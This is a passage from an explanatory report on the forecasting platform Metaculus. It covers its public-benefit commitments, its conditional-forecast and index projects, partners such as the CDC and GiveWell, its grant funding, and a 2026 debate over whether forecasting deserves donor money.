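Metaculus probably never published the annual reports, though it may have reported to its shareholders privately. The closest public document is its review of 2022, which mentions the new legal status and the three benefits. An update from February 2025 describes projects and partners but does not go through the commitments. Metaculus's news page for February to October 2025 has no public benefit report, and neither does EA Forum's *Metaculus*, a list of posts about the company that runs to early 2026. Both include a "Community Giving Report" from October 2025, but its title suggests it concerns donations. In autumn 2026 Metaculus still called itself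 a public benefit corporation on its website.

### The programme of October 2024

Chevalier's post of 22 October 2024 gives the fullest account of what Metaculus meant to do for the public under Turan. Chevalier wrote that forecasts had to be trustworthy, which meant calibrated, accurate and hard to manipulate, and interpretable, because newcomers "do not know what to do with a 75% forecast". The questions also had to be relevant, so that a definite answer would change someone's mind. Chevalier promised quick experiments and prototypes over the following months.

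One of Chevalier's proposals was that forecasters, who usually receive finished questions, should draft them with the people who need the answers, sometimes by challenging each other's versions. Metaculus has done part of this. By February 2025 it hosted 40 volunteer-run spaces called Communities, most of them unlisted because they served small groups such as college courses. In September 2025 the organisers of a tournament about animals asked the public to suggest questions. There is no clear sign that participants have drafted questions by challenging each other's versions.

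Chevalier's proposals for decision makers relied on conditional forecasts, which estimate an outcome assuming something else happens first. One example was the size of the British economy in 2030 if the country voted in 2016 to leave the European Union. Such forecasts can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, 40 of them with a recession. The government passes a stimulus in 30 of the recessions and in no other future. Unemployment is high in 15 of the 30 futures with a stimulus, in seven of the ten recessions without one, and in none of the rest. A good forecaster would put the risk of high unemployment at 50 per cent with a stimulus and 10 per cent without one. A minister might conclude that the stimulus is harmful, although in a recession it cuts the risk from 70 to 50 per cent.

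This problem is called confounding, and Chevalier had no complete solution. One idea was to ask about policies a government had credibly committed to well in advance. Another was to ask forecasters directly how much an action would change the outcome. That avoids the confounding, but the answers can't be scored because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

Metaculus began offering pairs of conditional questions in February 2023, before Turan arrived. It used them again for the 2024 US presidential election, when forecasters gave very different chances of Russian territorial gains in Ukraine depending on who won. Only one candidate could win, so only one forecast in each pair can be checked against what happened.

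Chevalier also wanted to join conditional forecasts into trees, so that a reader could set one event to true or false and watch the other probabilities change. Metaculus released an experimental feature for linking questions in August 2025 and ran a $5,000 contest for it the following spring. Metaculus' *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* announced a more ambitious product in February 2026. Radiant is a separate app in which users map forecasts and the causal links between them, while AI suggests questions and connections and supplies forecasts. It was still a prototype, and Metaculus had yet to add some features, including the ability to simulate scenarios.

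Indexes, which combine related forecasts into one measure, are the clearest success. Metaculus gives each question a weight and a direction, which determine how much a rising forecast moves the index and whether it moves up or down. The first index, on how ready the world is for artificial general intelligence, was online by February 2025. Indexes on AI's spread through society and threats to US democracy followed in July and September. According to Metaculus (2025), the democracy index has 39 questions and comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy. That fits Turan's 2024 promise of indexes built from dozens of forecasts. Metaculus can score each question in an index, but no future event will show whether the chosen questions and weights measured "readiness" well.

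The proposals for ordinary readers are harder to trace. Chevalier planned a "consumer view" of the site that would put the reasoning ahead of the forecast number, with software to pull the main arguments and base rates (how often similar events have happened) out of long comment threads. Metaculus added a button for forecasters to press when a comment changed their minds, a "Comments of the Week" feature and prizes for good comments. It is unclear whether it released the consumer view. There is also no sign of the promised new method of combining forecasts, and the site's FAQ still describes the old one.

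### Who has used the forecasts

The most prominent user is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Metaculus reported that the CDC had for the first time included combined probability estimates in its outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season, and that eight Pros had sent the agency regular forecasts and analysis. Metaculus's work with the CDC predates Turan; it ran a flu forecasting contest in support of the agency in 2023.

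GiveWell, which researches where charitable donations do the most good, used Metaculus when the US government was cutting foreign aid in 2025. GiveWell (2025) reports gathering forecasts from 11 outside experts, 25 superforecasters, its own staff and Metaculus users. It concluded that large cuts to health aid were plausible but that nobody could predict them with any confidence. It planned to keep collecting forecasts as "one of many pieces of information".

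In both cases an institution thought Metaculus forecasts worth including, but neither case shows that it acted differently as a result. To show that, an organisation would need to record its plans before seeing the forecast, then what it did afterwards and why. There is no clear public example of this among Metaculus's partners.

More than 17,000 people from over 100 countries registered for the 2025 contest with the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, over ten times as many as the year before. Registering is easier than forecasting, however, and Bridgewater uses the contest partly to recruit. Metaculus said the first edition had led to several job offers. It also counted over 3,000 forecasters in its yearly contest with the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog's *Open Thread 419* later gave the final number as 2,975, close to Metaculus's count.

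Metaculus now advertises more than 4 million predictions on over 24,600 questions, both about four times the September 2022 figures. It is unclear how many of the new predictions came from bots.

Metaculus has also published several large forecasting projects since the start of 2025:

- February 2025: a 65-page report with the statistics website Our World in Data, in which Pros forecast 30 measures of human progress, some of them 100 years ahead. The project began in 2022.
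- September 2025: an eight-page outlook for the budgets of two US research agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The Pros expected both to avoid deep cuts.
- October 2025: a policy forecasting challenge with the research organisation RAND, with $10,000 in prizes.
- April 2026: a hub for forecasts about AI and jobs, in partnership with two philanthropic organisations, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation.

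The jobs hub comes closest to Chevalier's idea of forecasts that a non-specialist can use. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes live charts, downloadable data, a page on Washington State, and conditional questions about a future in which AI stops improving. The main finding at launch was that Metaculus forecasters expected employment to fall by about 3 per cent over the next decade, while the US government projected that it would grow by about as much. This shows policymakers that the official projection is open to dispute, but it will take years to find out which forecast is closer.

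### Grants and paid work

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been a major funder of Metaculus. The following figures come from its grant pages and those of Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 | Forecasts about machine learning |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | The platform and Metaculus's services |
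| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | The platform |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | The platform |
| Not shown | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with people |

The total is almost $11.9 million. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) gives the date of the largest grant. Open Philanthropy said in *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) that it expected more accurate forecasts in its fields, such as AI and biosecurity, to help people working in them make better decisions. That grant arrived in the month Turan took over.

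The tournament grant came from a different budget. According to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments*, Metaculus won the grant through a call for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks, and Open Philanthropy counted it as spending on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy lists it above the April 2024 grant, and the rest of the list runs from newest to oldest, so the tournament grant probably dates from that spring or later.

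Clients can also pay Metaculus for a tournament, a private copy of the platform, a team of Pros or a workshop. In September 2025 Metaculus advertised for a head of consulting, which suggests it wanted to grow this business. How much it earns from clients is unclear.

Some clients are also funders. Coefficient Giving's fund for economic growth commissioned the report on research budgets. The British research agency ARIA helped pay for Radiant, and one of its study groups was among the app's first users. These organisations may well find the work useful, but their use of it is weaker evidence of demand than use by a client with no other stake in Metaculus.

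Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. It gave no reason in its notice but said it would keep making "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as the one for AI. Work on AI may therefore get funding more easily than a general forecasting site. The forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote in April, in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, that a grant related to his newsletter would not be renewed.

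Any effect on Metaculus is hard to see from outside. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy listed no grants to Metaculus after those in the table, so the platform money may have run low before the fund closed. Metaculus launched the jobs hub about three weeks after the closure and has continued to run tournaments, but prize pools of a few thousand dollars are weak evidence of whether it can pay its staff.

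### Is forecasting worth the money?

Shortly after the closure, the forecaster Marcus Abramovitch published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum. Abramovitch had once ranked first on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, so he had some reason to want forecasting to matter. He estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent close to $100 million on forecasting. He saw very little evidence that a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision, whereas donors to other causes could point to lives saved from malaria or hens freed from cages. He also argued that if forecasts were so useful, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions, not to platforms.

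Abramovitch named Metaculus as an organisation that "continues to receive millions of dollars per year". That was true from 2022 to 2024, when its platform grants averaged $3.75 million a year. The funder's list does not support the claim for 2025, although Metaculus may still have been spending the earlier money.

Several commenters on the article defended forecasting but not the amount spent on platforms. A member of the Swift Centre, which advises organisations on their decisions, thought Metaculus deserved support as a public source of information, since many useful questions would never attract enough traders on a commercial market. But he suggested hundreds of thousands of dollars for such platforms, far less than the $2.75 million of 2024. He had an interest in the answer, since he wanted more funding for advisory work like his own. A colleague who liked Metaculus said it had absorbed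 a lot of money in five years and "not clearly changed much".

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, gave the longest defence. He said forecasts had influenced AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials, but most of the details were confidential. He thought it fairer to compare forecasting with think tanks, whose benefits are also diffuse, than with malaria nets. His argument supports Metaculus less than his own institute, because he thinks ordinary platforms don't attract the experts policymakers rely on, and officials can't easily cite them in government reports. The CDC outlook is a partial exception, though the agency also had a team of paid Pros to explain the numbers.

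A grant-maker at the charity Founders Pledge thought it was too soon to judge. When he investigated a grant to set up forecasting at a security think tank, almost everyone he interviewed valued the process more than the final probabilities, because it made people ask clearer questions and expose their disagreements. He knew of no major institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 65 per cent than to one of 63. If the interviewees are right, Metaculus's workshops and Radiant may do more good than a slightly more accurate Community Prediction.

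Another participant had written questions on Metaculus to get answers he wanted, but he rarely changed his mind because few people forecast on them. He wanted donors to pay for forecasts on important questions instead. A researcher who collects predictions of social science results replied that even five forecasts capture much of the benefit of a crowd. But her evidence came mostly from people who knew the field, and someone else doubted that a technical question on Metaculus would do as well. Bots could provide more forecasts on neglected questions at little cost, now that the best of them are close to the Pros on short-term questions, but it would still be unclear whether anyone acts on the answers. The same researcher was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which could test Abramovitch's main claim directly.
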